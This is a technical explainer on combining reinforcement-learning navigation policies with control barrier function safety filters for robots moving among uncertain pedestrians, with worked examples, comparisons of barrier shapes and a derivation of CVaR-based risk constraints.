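# Control barrier functions with reinforcement learning for robot navigation among uncertain moving obstacles

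## The basic parts: a learned policy, a safety filter and a moving crowd

Robot crowd navigation is the problem of moving a wheeled or legged robot to a goal through a space that people are also crossing. The robot can sense the people near it but not where they intend to go, and it has to pick a new velocity several times a second. Some people step aside, while others are looking at a phone or expect the robot to yield. The robot will hit people if it relies on all of them to make way, but it may never find a gap if it avoids every spot someone might step into.

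One design splits the work between two layers. A policy, trained by trial and error in simulation, maps the robot's observations to a proposed action, called the nominal action. A safety filter then checks the nominal action against a limit on how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. If the action passes, the filter sends it to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the nearest action that passes. The limit comes from a control barrier function (CBF), a tool from control theory that can be used to prove, under stated assumptions, that the robot will never collide. The design uses a learned policy because nobody has a good formula for finding a way through a crowd, and it adds the filter because training by reward does not impose a hard constraint.

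### How the policy learns

Reinforcement learning proceeds in time steps. At each step the policy receives an observation and outputs an action, and the simulator returns the next observation together with a number, the reward. In the standard account, which Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, summarise, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

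G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The crowd-navigation system in *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers a simulated wheeled robot by setting its forward speed and turning rate. The robot's observation covers the last three time steps and includes the direction and distance to the goal, the robot's own velocity, heading and radius, and the relative position, velocity and radius of each of 20 obstacles. The reward is +20 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. At all other steps, it is twice the number of metres the robot has moved closer to the goal, minus small penalties for turning and driving backwards.

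An action often affects the reward only much later. For example, a swerve two seconds into a run may prevent a collision at five seconds. Actor-critic training handles this delay with two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and it is the only one of the two that has to run on the robot. The critic estimates the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state if the robot keeps following the current policy. After a batch of simulated runs, the training algorithm compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate. It makes actions that turned out better than the estimate more probable and actions that turned out worse less probable. It then trains the critic on the same runs to improve its estimates.

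The −20 collision penalty is averaged in the same way, so a policy can increase its expected return by accepting some risk of collision. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, and without the progress reward, reaching the goal after 10 seconds is worth 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 7.3. A 6-second shortcut is worth about 10.9 if it succeeds and about −10.9 if it ends in a collision after 6 seconds. The shortcut therefore has the higher expected return as long as its collision risk is below about 17%. Raising the penalty tenfold, to −200, lowers this threshold to about 3%. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, and if every route carries some risk, a large enough penalty gives standing still the highest expected return.

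Kim (2026) objects in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that a negative reward discourages unsafe actions but leaves them all available. In Kim's crowd simulation with 20 moving obstacles, a policy without a filter collided in 19.4% of runs. An extra training penalty for closing in on obstacles too fast reduced that to 15.6%. In *DiffCVaR*, the unfiltered policy collided in 41.8% of runs in the main comparison and in 19.6% when it used a richer encoding of the crowd, so network design also matters a good deal.

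A trained network also comes with no guarantees in situations its training rarely covered. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of obstacles from 20 to 30 without retraining, the collision rate of the weaker unfiltered policy rose from 41.8% to 57.6%. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because a denser crowd is harder to cross.

### The barrier condition

The filter needs a model of how the robot responds to commands. The usual choice is a control-affine model,

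ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state (position, heading and whatever else matters), ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the action. The term f(x) is the drift, the motion that occurs whatever the command. The term g(x)u is the part that the action controls. "Affine" means that u enters only in this linear way, although f and g can be as nonlinear in x as the robot requires.

A barrier function h(x) defines safety. It is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For a round robot and a round obstacle, a common h is the squared distance between their centres minus the square of the sum of their radii. The states where h ≥ 0 make up the safe set. The designer wants this set to be forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in it never leaves.

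One could demand that h never decrease, but then the robot could never come any closer to an obstacle, even from across the room. One could also demand it only at the edge of the safe set, which is enough in theory but gives a controller no guidance until the last instant. The CBF condition lies between these. It lets h fall, at a rate that shrinks to zero as h does:

ḣ = ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α₀h(x)

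Here ∇h is the gradient of h, the direction in which it increases fastest, and the positive constant α₀ is the gain. If the robot uses up the whole allowance at every moment, h decays as h(0)e^(−α₀t), which approaches zero and never reaches it. With α₀ = 1 per second, h can lose at most 63% of its value in any one second. (The general theory allows a curve in place of the straight line α₀h, provided it increases and passes through zero.)

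A function h is a CBF if, at every state in question, some permitted action satisfies this inequality. The main theorem in *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) applies when h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the edge of the safe set. Any controller that always satisfies the inequality, and whose output varies smoothly enough with the state (is Lipschitz continuous), then makes the safe set forward invariant. The condition also draws the robot back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it slightly outside. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the robot inside it, then h meets the CBF condition for some choice of the curve.

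The theorem depends on the existence of "some permitted action". Until someone has checked that such an action exists within the robot's real speed and acceleration limits, h is only what Kim calls a candidate CBF.

### The filter as a projection

At a given moment the state is known, so the CBF condition is just a linear inequality in the action. Write a for g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), which measures how strongly each component of the action moves h, and b for −α₀h(x) − ∇h(x)·f(x). The filter then solves

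minimise ½‖u − ū‖² subject to a·u ≥ b,

where ū is the nominal action. A quadratic objective with linear constraints makes this a quadratic program (QP), a class of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

With a single constraint no solver is necessary. The actions that satisfy a·u ≥ b fill a half-space, and its boundary is perpendicular to a. If ū already lies in the half-space, the closest permitted action is ū itself. If not, the closest one lies on the boundary, straight along a from ū, so it has the form u = ū + λa for some positive λ. Putting this into a·u = b gives λ = (b − a·ū)/‖a‖². Both cases fit into one line:

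u = ū + a · max(0, b − a·ū)/‖a‖²

The quantity b − a·ū is the amount by which the nominal action falls short of the condition. The filter adds just enough motion in the most effective direction to meet it. The formula assumes that a is not zero and that the action has no other limits, such as a top speed. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to save computation time, because it trains in 4,096 simulated environments at once and would otherwise have to run a numerical solver in each one at every step.

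### One obstacle, worked through

Put the robot at the origin and let it control its velocity directly, so that f = 0, g is the identity and the action u is the velocity v. A still obstacle stands at (2, 0) m, and the combined radius is 1 m. The squared distance is 4, so h = 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient of h with respect to the robot's position is twice the vector from the obstacle to the robot, which is (−4, 0). With α₀ = 1 the CBF condition reads

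−4vₓ ≥ −3, or vₓ ≤ 0.75 m/s.

Suppose the policy proposes 1.5 m/s straight at the obstacle. Then a·ū = −6, which falls short of b = −3 by 3. Dividing this shortfall by ‖a‖² = 16 gives λ = 3/16, and the correction is (3/16) × (−4) = −0.75 m/s. The filter therefore reduces the speed to 0.75 m/s, half the proposed value.

The speed limit falls as the robot advances. It is (d² − 1)/(2d) at a distance d between centres, or 0.42 m/s at 1.5 m and 0.10 m/s at 1.1 m. If the policy keeps outputting 1.5 m/s, after three seconds the robot is about 7 cm from contact and barely moving. Doubling the gain to 2 would double the limit at every distance, and the filter would pass the original 1.5 m/s unchanged.

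This limit applies only to the velocity component toward the obstacle. If the policy had proposed (1.2, 0.9) m/s, which is also a speed of 1.5 m/s, the filter would have returned (0.75, 0.9) m/s, and the robot would have begun to pass the obstacle on one side. The filter never adds a sideways component in this example, so the policy must propose one for the robot to go around the obstacle.

The choice of h affects the allowed speed even when the safe set stays the same. Yang and colleagues define h as the unsquared distance minus the combined radius. In this example, h is then 1 and its gradient has length 1, so the same gain allows 1 m/s, compared with 0.75 m/s for the squared version. Gains from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same h.

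A computer also holds each action for a short interval, while the theorem assumes continuous control. For a velocity-controlled robot that stays in a bounded region, Yang and colleagues show that after k steps of length Δt, h is at least (1 − α₀Δt)ᵏ times its starting value, minus an error that vanishes as Δt shrinks. In the worked example, the discrepancy is on the safe side. After 0.1 seconds at 0.75 m/s, the robot has moved 7.5 cm and h is 2.706, just above the required 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

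This is about the easiest case, since a robot that sets its own velocity can stop instantly in front of a still obstacle. Kim ran 100 trials of such a robot among still obstacles at each of several gains and recorded no collisions, but a crude rule that only forbade overlap at the next time step did equally well, so success in this setting is weak evidence for a CBF. The model is still useful beyond toy problems. For obstacle avoidance, Yang and colleagues treat a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1, as a point moving in the plane with a commanded velocity, and let the policy control the twelve leg joints.

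A crowd brings one constraint per person, so the one-line formula is no longer enough. If a second stationary obstacle with the same combined radius is at (−1, 1.5) m and the policy proposes (1.5, 1.5) m/s, the action violates the condition for the obstacle ahead but satisfies the condition for the second. Correcting the violation gives (0.75, 1.5), which breaks the second condition because the forward motion had been carrying the robot away from that obstacle. The closest permitted action to the proposal is (0.75, 1.25). For two constraints, *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) handles separately the cases where neither, either or both need correcting, and checks that correcting one has not broken the other. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) treats larger numbers of constraints and finds that a formula built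 only from those the nominal action violates does not always give the exact projection. A general QP solver avoids this problem but takes more time.

### Origins

Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics of control barrier functions to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays in a set exactly when h does not decrease at the set's edge. In the 2000s, researchers developed a similar idea, barrier certificates, to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. A certificate shows that a given system is safe but does not choose actions. The first "control" versions did, but they required that h never decrease. The modern condition, with its −α₀h term, is less restrictive. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, put this condition into a QP and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control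 and lane keeping. Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, combined barrier certificates with a model of the robot that they learned as it moved. They tested the method on a real brushbot, whose dynamics are complicated and change over time. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, describe theirs as the first algorithm to combine CBF controllers with model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without learning to predict the environment. They tested it only in simulation, on keeping a pendulum upright and on controlling one car in a line of five. With the filter, the car kept its minimum gap throughout training, whereas almost all trials without it included a collision, even late in training.

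### The simulated crowd

Much of the newer work on crowds tests robots in a simulated 12 m by 12 m square, which *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes as widely used. The robot has to cross to a goal among people represented as moving discs. The discs follow the social force model, in which each disc accelerates toward its own destination and nearby discs push it away. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

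In these studies the obstacles are usually "uncooperative", meaning that they avoid each other but ignore the robot. Methods that assume both parties will help avoid a collision therefore do badly. The well-known optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) method collided in 58.3% of runs with only five such obstacles in the 2025 study, and in 47.4% with 20 in *DiffCVaR*, which used a different robot and different obstacle motion. Real pedestrians mostly watch where they are going, so the simulated crowd is probably harder to navigate than a real one in this respect. It is easier in other ways, such as having perfectly circular obstacles and giving the robot the exact positions of those within its range.

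The studies share a floor plan, but their obstacle and robot settings differ. In the 2025 study, obstacles have radii of 0.3 to 0.5 m and top speeds of 0.3 to 1.2 m/s along each axis, while the robot is controlled through its acceleration and can reach 2 m/s along each axis. *DiffCVaR* fixes the obstacle radius at 0.4 m, draws obstacle speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, and limits its wheeled robot to 1.5 m/s, so the fastest obstacles match the robot's top speed. With 20 obstacles in 144 square metres, there are about 7 square metres per obstacle.

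Three rates summarise a batch of runs. The success rate is the share that reach the goal, the collision rate is the share that end in contact, and the timeout rate is the share that run out of time. In *DiffCVaR* they add up to 100%. A low collision rate means little without the other two, because a filter can prevent collisions by barely letting the robot move. The 2025 study does not report a timeout rate. It reports the share of runs in which the filter's optimization had a solution at every step, and it requires this for a success, so its success rate measures something different from the one in *DiffCVaR*. One very cautious setting in the 2025 study had no collisions and a success rate of 0.8%.

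Small differences between methods may be due to chance, given the number of runs. *DiffCVaR* and Kim's simulation each use 500 runs per condition. If the runs are independent, a measured collision rate of 20% has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. With the 120 obstacle configurations of the 2025 study, the margin is about 7 points. The three studies are also not independent of one another, since all come from the University of Michigan and Kim is an author of each.

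## Barrier functions for obstacles that move

In the worked example, the robot could always make itself safe by stopping. Once the obstacle moves, stopping may not be enough, because h can fall while the robot stands still. The rate of change of h gains a term for the obstacle's motion, and the CBF condition becomes

ḣ = ∇h·[f(x) + g(x)u] + ∂h/∂t ≥ −α₀h

The action u appears only in the first term. Kim describes ∂h/∂t as a virtual drift that the robot cannot control. When the obstacle's approach lowers h too fast, the robot's own motion must compensate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the invariance theorem also holds for this condition under the same smoothness assumptions. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) proves a version for obstacles whose velocity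 may lie anywhere in a given set. Some permitted action must then meet the condition for every velocity in the set. Both results assume continuous motion from a safe start, so they do not cover a person whom the sensors detect too late for the robot to react.

### The worked example with an approaching obstacle

Keep the obstacle at (2, 0) m and the other numbers as before, but let the obstacle approach at 1 m/s. The value of h is still 3, but the obstacle's motion alone now lowers it by 4 per second. The condition reads

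−4vₓ − 4 ≥ −3, or vₓ ≤ −0.25 m/s,

so the robot has to retreat at 0.25 m/s or more. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s forward, the filter changes the velocity by 1.75 m/s, compared with 0.75 m/s when the obstacle stood still.

The condition still allows the gap to close at 0.75 m/s, but the obstacle alone closes it at 1 m/s, so the robot must retreat at 0.25 m/s or faster. The required speed rises as the obstacle gets nearer, to 0.58 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m, 0.90 m/s at 1.1 m, and 1 m/s at contact. A robot that can match the obstacle's velocity always has a permitted action against a single obstacle, since matching it keeps h constant. But if the robot can reverse at only 0.5 m/s, it has no permitted action once the distance falls below 1.62 m. For that robot, h is only a candidate CBF, even though it worked for a still obstacle.

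Moving sideways does not help at that instant, because the gradient of h points along the line between the two centres. It changes h only after that line has turned. Much of the work on barrier shapes is meant to make the filter account for the obstacle's motion earlier and more accurately.

### Squared distance and robots with inertia

Write p for the robot's position minus the obstacle's, v for the robot's velocity minus the obstacle's, and R for the combined radius. The barrier used so far is

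h = ‖p‖² − R²

A person standing 2 m away and a person running at the robot from 2 m away give the same value of h. The filter accounts for the difference only through ḣ = 2p·v. Wang and colleagues (2025) call the resulting behaviour myopic because the robot may come too close to an obstacle before reacting.

A worse problem arises when the robot's action is an acceleration, as it is in many models of robots with inertia. Because ḣ = 2p·v contains no acceleration, the action cannot change ḣ immediately. If such a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s toward a still obstacle 2 m away, ḣ is −6 but the condition requires at least −3, so no action can satisfy it at that moment. The set h ≥ 0 is also too large, because it includes states in which the robot is about to hit something and cannot brake in time. Kim repeated the trials among still obstacles with an acceleration-controlled robot, using the crude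 rule that had prevented every collision for a velocity-controlled robot. Even adapted to look two steps ahead, the rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of runs.

The standard remedy is to differentiate again. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, build a chain of conditions that ends where the action appears. For squared distance the chain has two links. Define a second function ψ = ḣ + α₁h, and require ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ. Written out, this is

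ḧ + (α₁ + α₂)ḣ + α₁α₂h ≥ 0,

and for an obstacle at constant velocity ḧ = 2‖v‖² + 2p·u, which does contain the acceleration u. With constant gains, as here, this is the exponential CBF that Ames and colleagues describe.

Suppose the robot in the worked example is at rest, the obstacle approaches at 1 m/s, and both gains are 1. The condition becomes 2 − 4uₓ − 8 + 3 ≥ 0, so the robot must accelerate backwards at at least 0.75 m/s². But the guarantee holds only if h and ψ are both zero or positive at the start. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) emphasises that the controller keeps the robot inside the overlap of the sets where h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0, which is smaller than the original safe set. Here ψ is −4 + 3 = −1, so the robot starts outside the overlap and the guarantee does not apply.

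The gains also matter more than they did for a velocity-controlled robot. Kim limited the robot's acceleration to 5 m/s² and recorded no collisions at top speeds from 1 to 5 m/s when both gains were 2 or below. With both gains at 5 and a top speed of 3 m/s, 82% of runs ended in a collision. High gains let the robot approach fast and brake too late.

### The collision cone

Another way to bring acceleration into the first derivative is to put velocity into h itself. Draw the two tangents from the robot to a circle of radius R around the obstacle. If both parties keep their velocities, they will collide exactly when the robot's velocity relative to the obstacle points between the tangents. Fiorini and Shiller used this idea in their velocity obstacle of 1998. The collision-cone barrier is zero on the tangents and negative between them:

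h = p·v + ‖p‖‖v‖ cos φ, with cos φ = d/‖p‖ and d = √(‖p‖² − R²)

Here φ is half the angle between the tangents, and d is the length of a tangent from the robot to the circle. When the robot is 2 m from the circle's centre and R = 1 m, φ is 30°. If the obstacle approaches a stationary robot at 1 m/s, h is −0.27. If the robot sidesteps at 0.58 m/s, the obstacle just misses it and h rises to zero, so the robot doesn't have to retreat. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Control Barrier Functions in Dynamic UAVs for Kinematic Obstacle Avoidance*, applied the cone to simulated quadrotors and found that the higher-order distance barrier was more conservative and failed in some of their scenarios.

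The prediction depends on constant velocities. *Sliding Mode Control for Safe Trajectory Tracking with Moving Obstacles Avoidance* (2026) justifies a similar assumption by noting that pedestrians and vehicles often move at nearly constant velocity or along circles. Even when velocities are constant, the cone does not account for how soon a collision would happen. A robot moving at 1 cm/s toward a person 10 m away is outside the safe set, even though it would not reach them for 15 minutes.

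Each person in a crowd adds a collision cone, and together the cones can cover every direction. *Beyond Collision Cones* (Park, Kim and Panagou, 2025) shows an example in which a robot is surrounded by ten moving obstacles and the cone constraints have no common solution, although there is free space nearby.

### The dynamic zone

Wang and colleagues keep the distance barrier and enlarge the obstacle when it and the robot are closing in on each other:

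h = ‖p‖² − R²(1 + Δ), with Δ = max(0, −p·v/(‖p‖‖v‖))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the relative velocity and the line to the obstacle. Δ is 1 in a head-on approach, 0.5 when the relative velocity points 60° to the side, and 0 when the robot and obstacle are moving apart. The squared radius at most doubles, so the radius grows by at most 41%. In the worked example, h drops from 3 to 2, and the required retreat speed rises from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s if the zone is held at that size. The extra radius hardly matters far from the obstacle, so it doesn't forbid distant approaches as the cone tends to.

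However, the zone depends only on direction, so a person creeping toward the robot gets the same margin as a person running at it. Wang and colleagues also did not prove that some permitted action always exists. The zone is not a valid CBF for the kinematic bicycle, a simple model of a car-like robot. When Park and colleagues tested it on that model, the QP became infeasible in 1.7% of runs with a single obstacle, and the success rate was close to zero with more than 50 obstacles.

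### The dynamic parabolic barrier

Park and colleagues define safety in the plane of relative velocities, as the cone does, but let the boundary depend on distance and speed. They turn the axes so that the first lies along the line between robot and obstacle. Call the two components of relative velocity v∥, which is negative when the gap is closing, and v⊥, the sideways part. The dynamic parabolic CBF is

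h = v∥ + λv⊥² + μ, with λ = k_λ d/‖v‖ and μ = k_μ d,

where k_λ and k_μ are positive constants. The condition h ≥ 0 limits the closing speed to μ + λv⊥². More clearance raises the limit, and so does sideways motion. At d = 0 both terms vanish and any closing speed is too high.

The table applies the four formulas to three relative velocities, each at a distance of 2 m with R = 1 m. The parabolic constants are k_λ = 0.144 and k_μ = 0.505. *SC3BF* (Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) used these values for a car-like robot and obstacles with this combined radius. The units differ between columns, so only the signs can be compared across columns.

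| Relative velocity | Distance | Cone | Dynamic zone | Parabolic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 m/s, head-on | 3 | −0.05 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 m/s, head-on | 3 | −0.54 | 2 | −1.13 |
| 3 m/s, 45° to the side | 3 | 0.95 | 2.29 | −0.87 |

Only the parabolic barrier separates the slow head-on approach from the fast one by sign. In the last row it is stricter than the cone: at constant velocity the obstacle would miss by 0.41 m, yet the parabolic barrier counts the state as unsafe because the closing speed is high. The parabola therefore permits some motions that the cone forbids and forbids some that the cone permits. (The filter can still step in where the value is positive.)

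Park and colleagues prove that, with suitable constants, the barrier is valid for the kinematic bicycle with limited acceleration and steering. The proof covers one obstacle moving at constant velocity. It also assumes that the robot never drops below a positive minimum speed and that its distance to the obstacle stays above a fixed multiple of R. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu point out that the controller enforces neither assumption. The minimum speed assumption is hard to meet in a crowd, where a robot often needs to stop.

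Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu's alternative, the shifted cone, keeps the cone's straight edges and moves its tip. It allows a closing speed of up to κdᵖs², where s is the robot's speed and κ and p are constants, and applies the cone test only to closing speed above that limit. This can only enlarge the cone's safe set. They prove that, with one obstacle, some positive κ always keeps the QP feasible without requiring a minimum speed or extra clearance. But this allowed closing speed falls to zero when the robot stops, so a stationary robot with someone walking straight at it is again outside the safe set.

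### How the shapes perform in crowds

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of their controller, each with a different barrier function, in tests with five obstacles and position noise of 0.05 m. All three could adapt their risk level, which sets how cautiously the filter treats uncertain motion.

| Barrier | Success | Collision | Feasible throughout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dynamic zone | 0.917 | 0.058 | 1.000 |
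| Distance | 0.859 | 0.133 | 1.000 |
| Collision cone | 0.548 | 0.067 | 0.615 |

The cone did poorly mostly because the optimization had no solution at some step in 38.5% of its runs, and the study does not count such runs as successes. The zone's lead over plain distance is less certain. The distance and cone rates do not correspond to whole numbers of runs out of the study's 120 configurations, but they do for 135, so the three versions may not have been tested on the same crowds. With samples of that size, a 6-point difference in success could be chance, while the difference in collisions is at the edge of what chance would explain.

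The distance barrier may look surprisingly good for a robot that takes acceleration commands. This controller works in discrete time and checks h at the next step, so acceleration enters the constraint, but its effect is weak. At the limit of 3 m/s², it shifts the next position by only 1.5 cm along each axis. With the dynamic zone, acceleration also changes the next relative velocity and therefore the size of the zone, so the filter has a second way to affect h.

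Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu compared the velocity-based shapes on a simulated car-like robot, using a conventional goal-tracking controller instead of a learned policy. They tested each method on the same 100 random crowds. The cone succeeded in 22% of runs with 20 obstacles, 6% with 50 and none with 100. The parabolic barrier reached 84%, 48% and 17%, and the better of two shifted cones reached 92%, 67% and 27%. In successful runs with 20 obstacles, the shifted cone's average correction was about a seventh of the parabolic barrier's. The parabolic barrier's large lead over the cone is independent evidence in its favor, since Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu had no part in developing it. However, its drop in success as obstacles were added tempers the claim of Park and colleagues that their method keeps a high success rate in dense crowds. Every obstacle in this comparison had a radius of 0.7 m, the largest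 that Park and colleagues used, so 100 of them left much less room.

The choice of barrier also affects what a policy learns. In *DODGER*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid among up to 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s. They used the barrier to guide training and ran no filter afterwards. They changed only the barrier between runs and counted training as converged when the success rate averaged at least 95% over three evaluations. Training converged after 114 million simulated steps with the parabolic barrier and 166 million with a distance barrier in exponential form. With the cone barrier, training had not converged after 600 million steps and never got past the second of four difficulty stages. The final policy trained with it succeeded in 23% of runs, timed out in 76% and collided in 1%. Frequent timeouts with few collisions would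 be expected from a barrier that treats every approach as dangerous.

The distance policy reached the goal reliably but usually commanded fast turns. Its commanded yaw rate (rotation speed about the robot's vertical axis) was within 10% of the 1 rad/s limit in 87.08% of samples, compared with 5.48% for the parabolic policy. The robot could not follow all of these commands. Its measured yaw rate exceeded 0.9 rad/s in 18.80% of samples with the distance barrier and 0.87% with the parabolic one.

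### Why the distance barrier gives poor steering guidance

In the model used in *DODGER*, the actions are forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and yaw rate ω. Turning rotates the robot's velocity (ẋ, ẏ), so it adds ω(−ẏ, ẋ) to the robot's acceleration. In the higher-order distance condition, this contributes ω times the coefficient

2(p_y ẋ − p_x ẏ)

The magnitude of the yaw-rate coefficient is twice the distance times the robot's speed times the sine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the line to the obstacle. When the robot heads straight at the obstacle, the sine is zero. With p = (−2, 0) m and a velocity of (1.5, 0) m/s, the coefficient is 2(0 × 1.5 + 2 × 0) = 0. Turning would take the robot around the obstacle, but at that instant the yaw rate has no effect on the constraint, so the QP can correct the accelerations but leaves the policy's proposed yaw rate unchanged.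 The coefficient changes sign as the robot's heading crosses the line to the obstacle, which reverses the preferred direction of turn.

The parabolic barrier only partly removes this blind spot. Differentiating its formula shows that the yaw coefficient is also zero when the robot heads straight at an obstacle that is stationary or moving along the same line. If the obstacle is crossing the robot's path, v⊥ is not zero, so turning immediately changes the term λv⊥². The distance coefficient is still zero then, because it does not include the obstacle's velocity.

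The vanishing coefficient explains why the distance barrier sometimes fails to restrain or direct yaw. It does not by itself explain near-maximum commands in 87% of samples, since a robot in a moving crowd seldom stays lined up with an obstacle for long. *DODGER* also tested the distance version with a penalty on yaw rate, which reduced the share only to 61.56%.

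## From uncertain obstacle motion to a CVaR constraint

In the last worked example, the obstacle approached at exactly 1 m/s. A robot can measure how fast a person is walking now, but the person may speed up or turn before the next control step. The obstacle's velocity enters the CBF condition through ∂h/∂t, so the condition becomes uncertain too. Write H for the amount by which an action meets the condition:

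H = ḣ + α₀h

An action is acceptable when H ≥ 0. If the obstacle approaches at speed s, the worked example gives H = −4vₓ − 4s + 3, so the robot has to retreat at s − 0.75 m/s or faster. When s is random, so is H, and the same action can satisfy the condition at one walking speed and violate it at another. The designer therefore has to decide which part of the distribution the filter should guard against.

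### Four constraints on a random quantity

The simplest constraint is on the mean, E[H] ≥ 0, but a robot that satisfies it can still hit someone in an individual run. *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames, 2020) considers this constraint reasonable only if what matters is the average over a large number of runs.

At the other extreme, a worst-case constraint requires H ≥ 0 for every possible motion, so it needs a bound on how people can move. A bell curve puts no upper limit on speed, so the designer has to choose a cutoff, and that choice determines how cautious the robot is.

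A chance constraint limits how often the condition may fail: P(H ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − β. With β = 0.1, the condition may fail for up to 10% of the possible motions, and the constraint does not limit how badly. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) constraint requires the average of H over the worst fraction β of outcomes to be at least zero.

The table gives the retreat speed, in m/s, that each of the four constraints requires of the robot for each of three people. Each person is 2 m away, and β = 0.1. The first person's approach speed follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The second and third walk at 1 m/s with 95% probability. In the remaining 5% of cases, the second speeds up to 1.2 m/s and the third runs at 3 m/s.

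| Constraint | Bell curve | 5% chance of 1.2 m/s | 5% chance of 3 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Chance constraint | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CVaR | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| Worst case | no finite speed | 0.45 | 2.25 |

The chance constraint treats the last two people alike because a 5% event falls within the 10% allowance, however severe the event is. For the possible runner, it is even looser than the mean constraint. CVaR distinguishes the two people and still requires a retreat speed that a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s could reach. The worst-case constraint would require 2.25 m/s because of an event with a 5% probability.

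### Definitions, and why CVaR implies the chance constraint

The value-at-risk (VaR) is the β-quantile of H, the value below which the worst fraction β of outcomes lies:

VaR_β(H) = sup{ζ : P(H ≥ ζ) ≥ 1 − β}

CVaR is the average of H below that threshold:

CVaR_β(H) = E[H | H ≤ VaR_β(H)]

This second formula is exact when H has a continuous distribution. If H takes only a few values, the average must cover exactly the worst fraction β, which can mean counting only part of a value's probability. For the possible runner, the worst 10% is the 5% at 3 m/s and another 5% at 1 m/s. Their average speed is 2 m/s, which gives the 1.25 m/s in the table. As β approaches 1, CVaR approaches the mean of H, and as β approaches 0, it approaches the lowest possible value of H.

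The constraint CVaR_β(H) ≥ 0 implies the chance constraint P(H ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − β. CVaR_β(H) is the average of H over the worst fraction β of outcomes. None of these values exceeds VaR_β(H), so VaR_β(H) ≥ CVaR_β(H) ≥ 0. By the definition of VaR, H ≥ VaR_β(H) with probability at least 1 − β, so H ≥ 0 with at least that probability.

An action can meet the chance constraint without meeting the CVaR constraint. For the person whose motion follows a bell curve, retreating at 0.51 m/s meets the chance constraint exactly, but the average of H over the worst 10% of outcomes is −0.38.

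Requiring VaR ≥ 0 is equivalent to imposing the chance constraint, and *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (2023) uses this equivalence for robots with a Gaussian estimate of their state. One practical reason to prefer CVaR is that chance constraints are generally non-convex, as *Chance Constraint Robust Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2020) notes before replacing them with stricter convex conditions. The actions that satisfy a chance constraint can form several separate regions, and a solver may stop in a region that does not contain the best action. If H is linear in the action, the actions that satisfy a CVaR constraint form a single convex region, whatever the distribution.

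### Signs and risk levels differ between papers

Much of the literature applies CVaR to a loss, where large values are bad, and requires the CVaR to be zero or negative. Taking −H as the loss converts between the two forms, because the average of the lowest values of H is minus the average of the highest values of −H. Papers also define the risk level differently. In *Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments*, Safaoui and Summers (2023) write α for the fraction in the tail, so their α = 0.2 corresponds to β = 0.2 here. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) averages over the upper 1 − α of losses, so its α = 0.9 corresponds to β = 0.1, and a larger α is more cautious.

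Mixing the conventions produces a different constraint. Kishida (2023), in *A Risk-Aware Control*, warns that bounding the CVaR of −h from above is not the same as bounding the loss-style CVaR of h from below. The loss-style CVaR of h averages the largest values of h, which are the safest outcomes. Ahmadi and colleagues print this loss-style formula for their safety value, although their text defines CVaR as the average of the worst values. Implementing their method from the printed formula therefore requires correcting the sign.

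### The CVaR barrier function

Ahmadi and colleagues work in discrete time, where the ordinary CBF condition requires h to keep at least a fraction ρ of its value at each step. (For the 0.1-second step and gain of 1 used earlier, ρ is 0.9.) Their CVaR barrier function puts the uncertain next value inside a CVaR:

CVaR_β(h(x_{k+1})) ≥ ρh(x_k), with 0 < ρ < 1

As with an ordinary CBF, h qualifies only if some permitted action meets this inequality at every state.

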